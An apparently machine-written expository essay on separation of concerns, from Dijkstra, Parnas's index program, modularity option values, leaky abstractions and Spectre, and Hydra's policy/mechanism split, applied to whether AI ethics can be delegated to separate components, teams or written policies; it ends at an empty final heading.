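# Separation of concerns, and system properties that resist being split into modules

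## What it means to separate concerns

Separation of concerns is a way of managing complexity in which people divide a problem into aspects, or concerns, such as a system's correctness, speed or security, and think about each one by itself. The phrase comes from computer science, where Edsger Dijkstra was using it by 1974, but the practice is older and wider. A hospital separates surgery from billing, and an architect leaves the wiring to an electrician. Some concerns separate well, but others, including safety and privacy, depend on how all the parts of a system behave together, so engineers who assign them to one part or one team may address only some of the problem. Developers of artificial intelligence would like to know whether a separate component, or a separate group of people, can take charge of an AI system's ethical behavior while everyone else works on making it capable.

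An extension lead in a British house illustrates the other basic terms. Each appliance on the lead is a module, a part that one party builds and everyone else uses only through its interface. The interface is everything that outsiders may know and assume about the module. For an appliance, that is the shape of the plug, the 230-volt supply and the wattage on the label. A manufacturer can redesign the inside of a heater without telling anyone, because nothing outside depends on it. The software engineer David Parnas called the deliberate use of this freedom "information hiding". Composition is the joining of parts into a whole, and a property composes if the whole has it whenever every part has it.

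If two heaters each run on 230 volts, the pair does too, so that property composes. Staying within an extension lead's current limit does not compose. A 2,000-watt heater draws about 8.7 amps, so a lead that can carry 13 amps can supply either heater alone but not both, which together draw 17.4. Anyone can predict this overload by adding up the ratings on the heaters' labels. The labels are not enough to predict a fire that starts because a heater stands too near a curtain, since neither the heater's label nor the curtain's gives the distance between them. Engineers call a property emergent when it arises from interactions in this way, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in 1999 is a well-known case.

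### Dijkstra's argument

In *On the role of scientific thought*, Dijkstra (1974) advised programmers to consider separately whether a program is correct, whether it is efficient, and whether anyone needs it. He wanted them to study one concern and treat the others as irrelevant for the moment, without forgetting that it is only one aspect of the program. He conceded that the separation may be "not perfectly possible" but defended it as the only technique he knew for putting one's thoughts in order. His claim is about how people think, and it leaves open whether the program itself can be divided in the same way.

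One of Dijkstra's examples shows what can happen when people don't separate concerns. A research laboratory was expecting a computer of a radically new design, and its staff had concluded that they needed a new programming language to exploit it. They never got started on designing the language because they insisted from the outset that it look almost exactly like FORTRAN, which their users already knew. Dijkstra accepted that it matters whether people adopt a tool, but he wanted the staff to postpone that concern until they had a language worth adopting.

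Dijkstra's distinction between correctness and desirability is more important for ethics. Some in his audiences objected that proofs of correctness could not help in business data processing, where specifications are vague and a firm may discover, once the program is running, that it has correctly built the wrong thing. Dijkstra compared such a firm to the parties in a business dispute who never wrote a contract, so no judge can settle who owes what. His remedy was to split the job of making something that satisfies a need into two tasks, "stating the properties" that would make a thing satisfy the need and making a thing guaranteed to have those properties. The specification is the interface between the users and the builders. He made the point again in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), where he described a program without its specification as half a conjecture.

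Separating the work of specifying a system from the work of building it makes it clear where to look if something goes wrong. But a builder can perfectly meet a specification that lists the wrong properties. Clients also tend to learn what they want by using what they asked for, so the specification is rarely finished when building begins. This is a nuisance for a payroll program, but it may be most of the difficulty in specifying ethical behavior, since people who agree that a system should be fair can still reject every definition of fairness the others propose.

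In a 1976 talk, Dijkstra asked how separated parts combine again. He argued that designers can claim to have composed a whole from parts only if they have stated the relevant properties of each part and those statements, together with the way the parts are joined, are enough to determine the properties of the whole. His model was the lemma, an intermediate result in a mathematical proof. One person can use the lemma to prove a theorem while another proves the lemma, and either can substitute a better proof without affecting the other, as long as the lemma stays the same.

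His counterexample came from the IBM 650, an early computer. A certain short program loop blew one of the machine's fuses, and the manual did not mention it. The maintenance engineer could argue that all programmers knew about the loop and ought to avoid it, while the programmers could argue that nothing in the manual said the machine had to blow a fuse. The combination was plainly defective, yet nobody could prove either the hardware or the software wrong, because no agreed interface specified which side was responsible for keeping the fuse intact.

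The same talk contains a rule about checking input. A part that receives input from another part should determine whether the input is legal, should not react to illegal input as if it were legal, and should not be damaged by it. If designers find this too demanding, Dijkstra wrote, they should regard the two components as one part. He had character strings and printer commands in mind, for which "legal" can be defined exactly. But the rule also applies to a component meant to catch unethical outputs. If the component cannot determine from its input which outputs are unacceptable, drawing it as a separate module on the design diagram does not make it separate.

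Dijkstra applied the same reasoning to people. One person can learn only so much, and skills fade without daily practice, so universities divide knowledge into disciplines. In *On the role of scientific thought*, he treated these disciplines as the natural modules of a culture. A good discipline is internally coherent, in that its knowledge supports its skills and its skills help extend its knowledge. It also has what he called "a thin interface" to the rest of human endeavor, meaning that its practitioners need little detailed knowledge of other fields. In *On the phenomenon of scientific disciplines* (1986), he wrote that a major test of whether a discipline's boundary is in the right place is how well people can study its topic in isolation. A badly placed boundary complicates life on both sides. His example was a government form that is hard for the citizen to fill out and then hard for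 the government to check.

He did not think people could place such boundaries at will. In the 1976 talk he said that successfully extracting a smaller concern from a larger one usually ranks as a scientific discovery. His example was his own theory of cooperating processes, which became simple only because he could leave out their relative speeds. On this view, a company cannot make ethics separable by drawing an organization chart; someone has to find out whether the rest of the work can proceed without it.

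### Separating the technical question from the moral one

Developers can delegate ethics to a component inside the system or to people outside it. Such a component evaluates or constrains what the rest of the system produces, like the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed in 2009. The people might be an ethics team, a review board or a philosophy department. The component works while the system is running and has only the data that reach it, whereas a team does much of its work before release, with whatever access and authority its employer grants. Either arrangement is useful only if everyone else can then safely focus on other concerns.

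The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a careful case for separation in 2018. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition leaves out the separate problem of figuring out which thing is right. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. If the assistant buys apples because it thinks the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. On Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment".

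Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the definition narrow. The problems that a broader one would include seemed to him much less urgent, and he expected many of them to need totally different techniques. The second reason is close to Dijkstra's test for a discipline: if two jobs call for different methods, different people can probably do them. But Dijkstra's builder receives a finished specification, while Christiano's aligned AI keeps working on the other half of the job, trying to find out what is right and judging when a question is worth interrupting the operator. So a good deal of the moral thinking happens inside the system instead of before it is built.

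Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. He thought the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even more problematic than the word "trying", and he considered clarifying that phrase part of the alignment problem. In Dijkstra's terms, "what H wants" is the interface between the two tasks, and in 2018 nobody had specified it. If the operator wanted something vicious, an AI aligned in Christiano's sense would try to supply it. This is not an objection to the definition, but it shows how much the definition leaves for someone else to settle.

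Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, doubted that the moral question can wait. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) examined what he called the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. He did not attribute this thesis to Christiano, whose view is more guarded, but the objection still applies to any plan that postpones the choice of values.

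Gabriel began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and he expected moral theories with that structure to be the easiest to build in. Rights fit less well because, on one common understanding, a right rules out certain acts however much good they would do. If an engineer represents a right as a penalty of 1,000 points for violating it, an agent that maximizes its total reward will violate the right whenever doing so gains it more than 1,000 points. A larger penalty only raises the gain needed. Engineers can put constraints on the optimization instead, though Gabriel pointed out that the most promising method of this kind required them to specify the constraints fully in advance and tended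 to satisfy them only approximately.

He saw another difficulty with Kantian and contractualist theories, which require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test reasons hypothetically. He linked that ability to an advanced grasp of natural language, which most agents in 2020 lacked. Language models have since weakened this part of his argument, but the part about optimization holds up better because developers still use reinforcement learning to train those models.

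Moral choices also affect the technical work. Some researchers had hoped to avoid specifying principles by having a system learn values from examples of human conduct. Gabriel replied that somebody must still pick the moral expert for the system to imitate, or decide whether the data should include the behavior of people who are manifestly unethical. What people do cannot by itself establish what they ought to do. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) notes that the possible targets of alignment, such as a person's instructions or well-being, differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, so the choice of target affects which technical approach is feasible.

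The two tasks may still be separable. Gabriel concluded only that the methods may influence which values engineers can encode, and he kept the simple thesis as a possible design aim that researchers would have to pursue deliberately. Christiano could accept that. Their remaining disagreement is about how much the people working on each task need to know about the other, or, in Dijkstra's phrase, how thin the interface can be.

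Researchers who divide the alignment problem often seem to neglect one half of it. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that work in the field leans toward the technical side. It described the split as a convenient way to limit a paper's scope, but one that tends to obscure how the two sides interact. According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), researchers often leave the underlying moral concept unspecified or conflate it with the behavior they want from the system. Both findings describe the lapse Dijkstra warned against, in which someone sets a concern aside for a while and ends up ignoring it. However, the findings are about papers and do not show that the resulting systems behave any worse.

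### Three questions about any separation

Engineers can check some properties of a system part by part, but not others. They can check the voltage of the appliances on an extension lead one appliance at a time. To check the load, they need the figure for each appliance and a rule for adding the figures up, which is nearly as good. To judge the danger from a nearby curtain, they have to look at the room. An ethical property might resemble any of these, and "produces no text from this list of banned phrases" is much more like voltage than "does not help anyone deceive a vulnerable person" is.

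Some concerns can be implemented in one place, as when a single fuse protects an electrical lead against overload. Wheelchair access cannot, because it depends on the width of every door and the height of every switch, and any tradesman who works on the house can spoil it. When a concern is spread out like this, a specialist can advise on it and inspect for it, but the other people on the job still have to do much of the work.

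Whether a separate part can judge a property depends partly on how much it needs to know about the rest of the system. A fuse responds only to the current, regardless of what is drawing it or why. An ethics team that understands a product only from a summary can object only to what the summary mentions. A component that screens requests to an AI system is limited in the same way. Someone who asks when a neighbor usually gets home from work may be planning a surprise party or a burglary, and the words of the request can be identical in both cases.

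## Parnas's index program and information hiding

By 1970 programmers widely agreed that they should divide large programs into modules, but they had said little about where to divide them. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, pointed out that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were highly modular. He compared two ways of dividing a program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. He chose a small program because a large system would have been impractical to treat thoroughly.

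The program produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index, which lets a reader find a title by any word in it. It takes a set of lines, such as book titles, and makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. Then it lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. If the only line is "Clouds bring rain", the index has three entries:

- bring rain Clouds
- Clouds bring rain
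- rain Clouds bring

A reader who remembers only that the title had "rain" in it can look under R.

### Two ways to divide the program

Parnas expected most programmers to make each major step of the processing a module. In this design, an input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the fixed-size unit in which the computer holds data). A circular-shift module builds a table from the stored lines that gives, for each shift, the number of the original line and the memory address of the shift's first character. An alphabetizing module sorts the table, an output module prints the index, and a master control module runs the others in sequence. Each module has a clear job, but the people writing the modules all need to know how the characters are stored in memory, including which spare character marks the end of a word.

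His alternative, which undergraduates had used successfully in class projects, starts from the decisions a designer might later want to change. A line-storage module stores the lines, and no other module depends on how. Other modules get a character by calling a function with the line, word and character numbers. For "Clouds bring rain", a request for the first character of the third word returns "r", whether line storage packs its characters tightly, spreads them out or keeps them on a disk. A circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, so other modules can treat the shifts as stored lines even if the shifter computes each character only on request. An alphabetizer offers a function that gives the position of the shift that comes first, second or tenth in alphabetical order. The input, output and master control modules remain, but they use these functions instead of reading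 shared tables.

Parnas then listed five decisions that programmers might well reverse. For example, a large job might not fit in memory all at once, and a small one might run faster with one character in each machine word.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the step-by-step design | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
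| Holding all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of writing them out | Circular shift, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list before printing starts | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

Parnas chose both the list of changes and the design that accommodates them, so the comparison doesn't show that information hiding makes every change easier. A cross-cutting concern, such as a new rule that every function must record its caller, would still affect every module.

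Parnas also claimed that the information-hiding design lets the groups writing the modules start working separately much sooner. They need to agree only on the names of the functions and on what information goes in and out. In the step-by-step design, they have to settle the layout of the shared tables together, which is a large part of the work. He also thought that a reader could understand the information-hiding design one module at a time, although he called this a subjective judgment.

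Parnas used "module" to mean a responsibility assigned to a programmer, not necessarily a distinct stretch of the finished code. He therefore conceded that the two designs could produce identical running programs. The designs would differ only in the versions of the program that people use to change, document and understand it. So a company can divide the work on a system without dividing the system itself, and the benefits Parnas described go to the people doing the work.

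The information-hiding design could also be much slower, because its modules constantly call one another's functions and each call takes time. Parnas proposed a tool to insert a function's code directly wherever another module used it. Programmers would still write the modules separately, but the separation might no longer be visible in the final code.

Parnas also found a mistake in his own circular shifter. Its specification required all the shifts of one line to come before those of the next, beginning with the original line. The other modules needed to know only that every shift would appear exactly once and that they could trace it back to its original line. He called the fixed order a design error because it ruled out a shifter that produced the shifts in alphabetical order, which would have left the alphabetizer with nothing to do. The conventional design was less restrictive on this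 point. A diagram of it in an earlier version of the paper (Parnas, 1971) shows the table of shifts "in arbitrary order".

Parnas warned readers not to confuse a good division into modules with a hierarchy, in which higher modules depend on lower ones but never the reverse. A hierarchy is useful because programmers can remove the upper levels and build something else on the lower ones. But the interfaces in a hierarchical system can still expose many decisions that ought to be hidden.

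Parnas advised starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them. He had also tried this on a translator for a simple programming notation. The same division into modules worked for a compiler, which translates a program before running it, and for an interpreter, which carries out the program's rules as it goes. The conventional divisions would have forced him to choose between a compiler and an interpreter at the outset.

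### What splitting a design is worth

Parnas argued that hiding decisions makes them easier to change, but he didn't put a value on the benefit. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School did so in *Design Rules* (2000) by treating each module as an option, a right without an obligation to use it. A company that pays for a new version of a module can keep the old one if the new one turns out worse.

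Splitting a design lets the company make this choice part by part. If engineers redesign the index program as a single piece and produce better line storage but a worse alphabetizer, the company has to accept both or neither. If the two are separate modules, it can take the new line storage and keep the old alphabetizer.

Rodrigues and Armada (2005) list the model's assumptions in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*. The value of each module is normally distributed, and its variance, a measure of spread, is proportional to the number of tasks in the module. The values of different modules are uncorrelated, so a good result in one does not make a good result in another more likely. Splitting the design into modules does not change the distribution of its total value.

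From these assumptions it is possible to work out how much splitting adds. Suppose that a redesign is on average worth the same as the version it would replace, and that the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ. Half the time the redesign is worse, and the company discards it and gains nothing. Averaged over the good and bad outcomes, the option is worth σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If the company splits the design into j modules of equal size, each has a variance of σ²/j and therefore a standard deviation of σ/√j. Each option is then worth about 0.4σ/√j, and the j options together are worth

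j × 0.4σ/√j = √j × 0.4σ.

So splitting a design into j modules multiplies the option value by the square root of j. If σ is £300,000, the option to replace the undivided design is worth about £120,000. With nine modules, each has a standard deviation of £100,000 and an option worth about £40,000, so the nine options together are worth about £360,000, three times as much. The returns diminish, since going from nine modules to sixteen raises the factor only from three to four.

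These figures leave out costs. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, accounted for the cost of running a separate design experiment on each module and for the module's "visibility", which reflects how much other modules depend on it. They then subtracted the cost of creating the modular architecture. A very fine division can therefore lose money even if every option it creates is worth something.

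Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001), tested whether the theory was useful for software by applying it to Parnas's index program. Their results were consistent with his conclusions and so mildly support them too, but the study modeled a textbook example and did not record what changes cost a real company.

The square-root result depends heavily on the modules being independent, and Rodrigues and Armada objected that in reality their values are correlated. If nine modules are perfectly correlated, they all turn out well or all turn out badly, so nine choices are no better than one. Splitting then pays only if the separate modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason. For cases in between, if the spread of the total value stays fixed, the factor becomes

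√(j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between any two modules. With nine modules and a correlation of 0.5, the factor falls from three to about 1.3.

Modules can also interfere with each other, so that improving one makes another work less well. Rodrigues and Armada noted that designers who split a system without understanding such dependencies may end up with something less valuable than they started with. The simulation in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* suggests that dividing too finely is worse than dividing too little. Too much integration slowed improvement and could leave a design stuck in an inferior form, but when the modules were too fine, the design went round in cycles without improving. This can happen when different teams make decisions that affect each other, because one team's improvement upsets another team's work, and the second team's correction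 then upsets the first team's work.

The same reasoning applies to a component that screens an AI system's outputs. Making it a separate module is worthwhile to the extent that developers can improve it without retraining the main system, and can improve the main system without rebuilding the component. If every new capability creates new kinds of output that the component has to recognize, developers can't improve the two independently, even though they are nominally separate modules.

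### When an interface leaks

Parnas designed his alphabetizer to hide from other modules when it did the sorting. The answers its functions return don't reveal this, but the time they take can often reveal it. An alphabetizer that sorts everything in advance makes its users wait at the start and then answers quickly, while one that sorts on request spreads the delay over many answers.

In his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the software developer Joel Spolsky made a general claim about such cases: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction, in his sense, is a simplified picture of something more complicated, and it leaks when its users still have to understand what it was supposed to hide. One of his examples was SQL, a language in which programmers describe the data they want and leave the database to work out how to find them. Some databases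 were much slower at finding records where a = b and b = c than when the programmer added the condition a = c. The extra condition follows from the other two, so both queries return the same records. A programmer who wanted the faster version had to study the procedure that SQL is meant to hide. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

Spolsky's "law" is a generalization from examples, and the words "non-trivial" and "to some degree" make it hard to refute. The programmer Michael Tsai replied four days later in *Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that Spolsky was basically right but his wording was slightly misleading. Tsai thought an abstraction is like a specification and can't fail. Either the implementation doesn't conform to it, or the implementation conforms but someone has picked the wrong abstraction for the purpose. On this view, the slow database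 conformed to its abstraction, because it returned the correct records and SQL doesn't guarantee speed. Tsai's account is more useful for repairing a leak, since it directs people to look for the missing guarantee.

A processor's instruction set is the interface that defines which operations software can use and what each one does to the data. By design, it doesn't specify how long an operation takes. This is information hiding of the kind Parnas recommended, and it has let manufacturers make processors faster for decades while old programs continue to run. But the omission became a serious security problem in January 2018, when researchers disclosed two kinds of attack on processors, Spectre and Meltdown.

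Speculative execution is one way to make a processor faster. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. When the program's next step depends on such a value, the processor guesses the step and carries on instead of waiting. If the guess proves wrong, it discards the results and goes back to where it was. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this discarded work affects security, which designers had assumed it did not. The work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and those traces affect how long later operations take. Someone who measures the timing can infer data they should not have been able to access.

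An archive clerk might make the same mistake by fetching a confidential file before checking the visitor's pass, then refusing to hand it over. The clerk has obeyed the rule against showing the file, but the file is now on the desk instead of in the basement. A visitor who notices how fast the clerk handles the next request may work out which file it was.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the Spectre weakness in Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors. Meltdown also leaked data through the cache, but it relied on a separate flaw that let instructions bypass memory protection before the processor stopped them. Kocher and colleagues described this flaw as specific to Intel. The widely installed patch for Meltdown did not protect against Spectre. During a Spectre attack, the processor still produces every result the instruction set requires, so checking those results would not reveal the problem.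 The researchers called for instruction sets to specify what a processor may and may not leak.

Computer scientists have since developed such specifications, which they call leakage contracts. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) illustrates them with a simple imaginary processor that takes 32 cycles to do a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract for this processor could state that every division may reveal its divisor. The processor satisfies the contract if any two runs of a program that an attacker can tell apart also differ in something the contract lists, provided that both runs start with the hidden parts of the hardware in the same state. Programmers then know, without studying the circuits, to keep secrets out of their divisors.

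A proof shows that if a program's secrets never affect anything on the contract's list, and the processor satisfies the contract, an attacker can't learn the secrets by observing the processor. One group can therefore check the program while another checks the hardware, much as Dijkstra's mathematicians could work on either side of a lemma. Both checks are necessary. A program that waits one second if the secret answer is yes and a hundred seconds if it is no will reveal the answer on any reasonable processor.

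So far, most proofs that a contract holds are for relatively simple processors with published designs. Commercial processors are far more complicated, and their makers keep the designs private, so outsiders have to test them for violations. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. A contract also covers only the observations its designers assume an attacker can make. One that accounts for timing may not cover an attacker who measures power consumption.

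An interface hides only what its designer thought to list, and even specialists looking for one well-defined kind of leak can easily leave something off. Long before the Spectre attacks of 2018, cryptographic programmers knew that timing could expose secrets, and they had rules to prevent it. A secret must not determine which instructions run next or which memory address the program uses, and it must not be an input to any instruction whose duration varies with its inputs. Reineke points out that Spectre showed modern processors leak more than those rules allowed for. *Granite* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. The cryptographic library HACL* relies on integer multiplication always taking the same time, but on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors it doesn't.

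## The Hydra operating system: policy apart from mechanism

Parnas's modules hide decisions that may later change. Some decisions are better left to a module's users, whose needs differ. An operating system shares a computer's processors, memory and devices among programs, and one such decision is which program runs next. A laboratory controlling an experiment needs an immediate response, while a payroll office wants to get through as much work as possible overnight. Computer scientists call the rule for what should be done a policy, and the machinery that can carry out many such rules a mechanism. If an operating system keeps the two apart, the laboratory and the payroll office can use the same mechanism with different policies.

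### Brinch Hansen's nucleus

In *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*, Brinch Hansen (1970) complained that most operating systems were designed for a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches or responding to events in real time. Users who needed a different one often found the system hopeless to modify. It was also hard to replace, because their other software relied on its conventions. The Danish company Regnecentralen therefore gave its RC 4000 computer a small core program, the nucleus, on which people could build whatever operating systems they needed.

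The nucleus can create, start, stop and remove a process, which is a program in execution, and it carries messages between processes. Suppose two programs, A and B, have to share a stretch of memory that holds only one of them. A parent process that controls both can stop A, copy it to disk, copy B in and start B. The nucleus provides the operations, and the parent decides when to use them. A child process can control children of its own, so several operating systems can run side by side. The nucleus's only restrictions are that a process can't give its children more than it has or control processes that aren't its descendants.

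Brinch Hansen wrote that the nucleus had "no built-in strategy", but he also wrote that active processes take turns on the processor, regardless of their place in the hierarchy. Taking turns is itself a policy, though a very simple one. If one department has nine busy processes and another has one, the first gets about nine-tenths of the computing time. An administrator who wants to divide the time equally between the departments has to work around the nucleus by stopping and restarting processes.

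### Scheduling in Hydra

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took the idea further with Hydra, which they built between 1971 and 1977. Hydra was a kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, for C.mmp, a computer that connected as many as sixteen minicomputers to one shared memory. In *Overview of the Hydra Operating System Development*, Wulf, Levin and Pierson (1975) credited Brinch Hansen with cogent arguments for separating policy from mechanism. They described their philosophy as an admission that they couldn't anticipate every way people might use the system. They wanted ordinary users to be able to write the programs that controlled how the machine was shared, and several such programs to run at once.

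*HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf, Levin and Harbison, 1981), a fuller account of the system, describes three practical problems with letting users' programs set policy. A user's program might contain bugs or be malicious, so it couldn't have direct access to hardware that could damage other people's work. It might also try to take over the whole machine. Finally, the system had to make scheduling decisions quickly, and switching from the kernel to a separately protected program and back was too slow to do for every decision.

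"Thus, we compromise," they wrote, and they called the compromise the principle of policy/mechanism separation. The kernel would make the rapid decisions by a fixed method, and a user-level program called a policy module would set the numbers that the method used. They called this kind of mechanism a "parametrized policy". It worked as follows:

1. The policy module creates a process and attaches a mailbox to it, where the kernel can leave messages.
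2. The module sets the process's parameters. These include its priority, the length of its turn on a processor and the amount of main memory it may occupy. The module doesn't set which processors may run the process, because that depends on the program the process is running.
3. The module hands the process to the kernel, which checks that the process will fit in memory and that at least one suitable processor exists.
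4. The kernel divides the processors among all the processes that policy modules have handed over. Those with higher priority go first, and those with equal priority take turns.
5. If the process uses up its allowance or has to wait too long for something, the kernel stops it and leaves a message in the mailbox. The message gives the reason, the resources the process has used and some figures on how busy the whole system is. The module then decides whether to restart the process, and with what parameters.

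In an example from Wulf and colleagues, the first of three processors is running process A (priority 50), the second is running B (priority 14), and the third is running C (priority 6). A fourth process, D (priority 20), can run only on the second processor and is waiting for a signal from A. When A sends the signal, the kernel puts D on the second processor because D outranks B. B can run anywhere and outranks C, so the kernel moves B to the third processor and C has to wait. The policy modules take no part in these moves, but they have largely determined the result by setting the priorities. If D's priority had been 10, D would have kept waiting and the other three would have stayed where they were.

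Policy modules could set the scheduling parameters but could not change the scheduling algorithm. For example, a user might want the process with the nearest deadline to run first. There was no parameter for deadlines, so a policy module could only approximate this rule by repeatedly revising priorities.

The kernel also enforced agreements between a process and its policy module. Sometimes a process had to finish a short series of steps without interruption because other processes couldn't proceed until it did. It could request a guaranteed period from the kernel, measured in sixtieths of a second. If its existing allowance covered the period, the kernel granted the request and then rejected any attempt by the policy module to stop the process early. If the allowance was too small, the kernel stopped the process and referred the request to the module, which could grant the extra time, restart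 the process without it or leave the process stopped. Wulf and colleagues considered this a good example of separating policy from mechanism, since the module determined how much time to give and the kernel made sure the process got it.

### Memory and protection

Policy modules had much less control over memory. Hydra divided memory into blocks called pages and kept the ones that didn't fit in main memory on slower disks. Each program specified its "working set", the pages it needed available, and the kernel kept all of them in main memory while its process was eligible to run. A policy module could limit the size of the working set and free memory by stopping the process, but it couldn't choose which pages the kernel would then move out.

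The designers kept that choice in the kernel partly because moving out a page that a program had altered could take 30 milliseconds, and the program might need the page again almost immediately. Still, the arrangement looks like an exception to their principle. In *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (2015), a collection of student reviews published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one student asked why the designers had made this exception. Another reported the designers' explanation that notifying a policy module of every page replacement would be inefficient and unsafe, though faster hardware might change the best choice.

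Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975) wrote the paper under review, which had the same title. In the abstract, they described a kernel composed "(almost) entirely" of mechanisms. They claimed that the policies left in the kernel only settle conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness requires. This seems to understate what the kernel decided. Wulf, Levin and Pierson acknowledged in the same year that they had also limited users' policies for the sake of efficiency. Fairness also involves a choice, because the kernel can give equal shares to processes, to policy modules or to the people who own them. On the RC 4000, equal shares for processes would have given one department nine times as much computing time as the other.

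The students found the separation cleanest in Hydra's protection system. A program could use a file or other object only if it held a capability for it, a protected reference that also listed the operations the program could perform. The right belonged to the program rather than to the person running it, so a user could create a database and a program for updating it, then let colleagues run the program without letting them open the files. The kernel checked the capabilities, while the program's author decided which updates to allow. One author could let anyone correct an address, and another could require a second person's approval, without any change to the kernel.

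### What the separation cost

Users wrote their own schedulers for Hydra, and several could run at the same time. The mailboxes worked well because a policy module that crashed couldn't crash the kernel, and a slow one delayed only its own processes. Wulf and colleagues were much less happy with the messages sent through them. A module might receive the message that a process had stopped waiting before the message that it had started to wait, so modules had to handle messages arriving out of order. It also took too long for the kernel to return a process to its module and for the module to grant it more time and restart it.

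They concluded that an efficient separation was possible in principle, "but we did not achieve it". They wanted to rethink the interface completely but had no firm idea how. This is fairly strong evidence of the inefficiency, because they were proud of the system as a whole and thought that designers should imitate much of it. But some of the overhead was due to the processors they had to use. They saw no inherent reason why switching between protected programs should take more than a dozen or so instructions.

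Programmers still run into the same problem. *PageFlex* describes a way to let programs outside the Linux kernel determine how Linux manages its pages. Earlier methods of delegating those decisions slowed the system down and sometimes required changes to applications. PageFlex uses eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel and checks them before they run. A policy written outside the kernel can therefore run inside it, close to the information it needs. Its author can supply much of the rule itself, whereas Hydra's designers supplied numbers to a fixed rule because consulting the rule's author at every decision would have been too slow.

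*Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) proposes moving all policy decisions from the kernels of individual servers to the cluster manager, the software that coordinates the servers in a large data center. It begins with a complaint from Hydra's designers that built-in policies, which supposedly work well on average, often fail in the special cases that matter to a particular user. In a data center the operator controls all the machines, so one program can set policy for thousands of them. Each server's kernel would keep only the mechanisms, much as Brinch Hansen intended for the nucleus.

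### Written policies for AI systems

Some AI companies now write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. These documents can be seen as policy, and training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model to bring its outputs closer to some target, as the mechanism. The same training methods could be used with a very different document, and people who know nothing about training can object to a sentence in the document and propose a better one. The Model Spec also lets businesses that build on OpenAI's models change some, but not all, of the models' default behavior, which is somewhat like setting Hydra's parameters.

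The comparison fails when someone changes the policy. When one of Hydra's policy modules changed a priority from 14 to 20, the kernel used 20. If OpenAI changes a sentence in the Model Spec, a model it has already trained stays the same until the company trains it further or includes the new sentence in the model's instructions. Even then, nobody can find the sentence inside the model, because training spreads its effects over a huge number of values that also affect everything else the model does. The Model Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI wants, but someone has to test the model to find out what it does.

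OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is closer to Hydra in this respect. It is a language model for classifying text, and an operator can use it to screen another model's inputs or outputs. The operator gives it a written policy and the text to classify according to that policy. A forum administrator could therefore rewrite a rule and have the classifier apply the new wording to the next post without retraining. The classifier also produces some written reasoning, which can help the operator find a badly worded rule, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the classifier reached its result that way.

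An operator often wants to apply several policies at once, and the classifier's accuracy on each doesn't determine its accuracy on all of them together. Suppose it applies each of five policies correctly to 90% of posts. If its mistakes on the policies are independent, it gets all five right for only about 59% of posts, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If it makes all its mistakes on the same posts, the figure is still 90%. The operator has to measure the combined accuracy directly.

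These figures rest on the assumption that each post has a correct classification, but the policy may not determine what that classification is. Suppose the forum's policy is "Remove posts that reveal someone's private information," and two posts arrive. In the first, a woman writes that her sister is in the hospital with a broken hip and would love visitors. The second gives a town councilor's home address, copied from a public register, and urges readers to go there at night and shout.

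If "private" means not already public, the classifier should remove the post about the sister and keep the one about the councilor, but if it means that the person concerned wouldn't want the information posted, the classifier should do the opposite. Both meanings are ordinary, and the operator's sentence doesn't specify which applies, so the classifier has to settle on one and thereby sets part of the policy. Hydra's kernel didn't have to choose between meanings of a priority of 20.

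The operator can add that a home address counts as private even if it appears in a public register. This settles the councilor's case, but it also covers the address that a plumber who works from home puts in his own advertisement. The operator can then add an exception for people who post their own details, and so on. Each addition moves a little more of the policy from the classifier to the text. A text that covered every case would be enormous, and its writer would have to foresee every post.

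Human moderators have to interpret rules too, and a forum with ten moderators may get ten readings of "private". But the operator can ask a moderator which reading she uses and expect her to keep to it. With a classifier, the operator has to infer the reading from how it classifies sample posts, and the reading may change when the developer releases a new version. The operator's policy would then have changed without anyone editing it. In Parnas's terms, the developer can't improve the module freely, because its users depend on something the interface doesn't specify.

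### Whether a mechanism can be neutral

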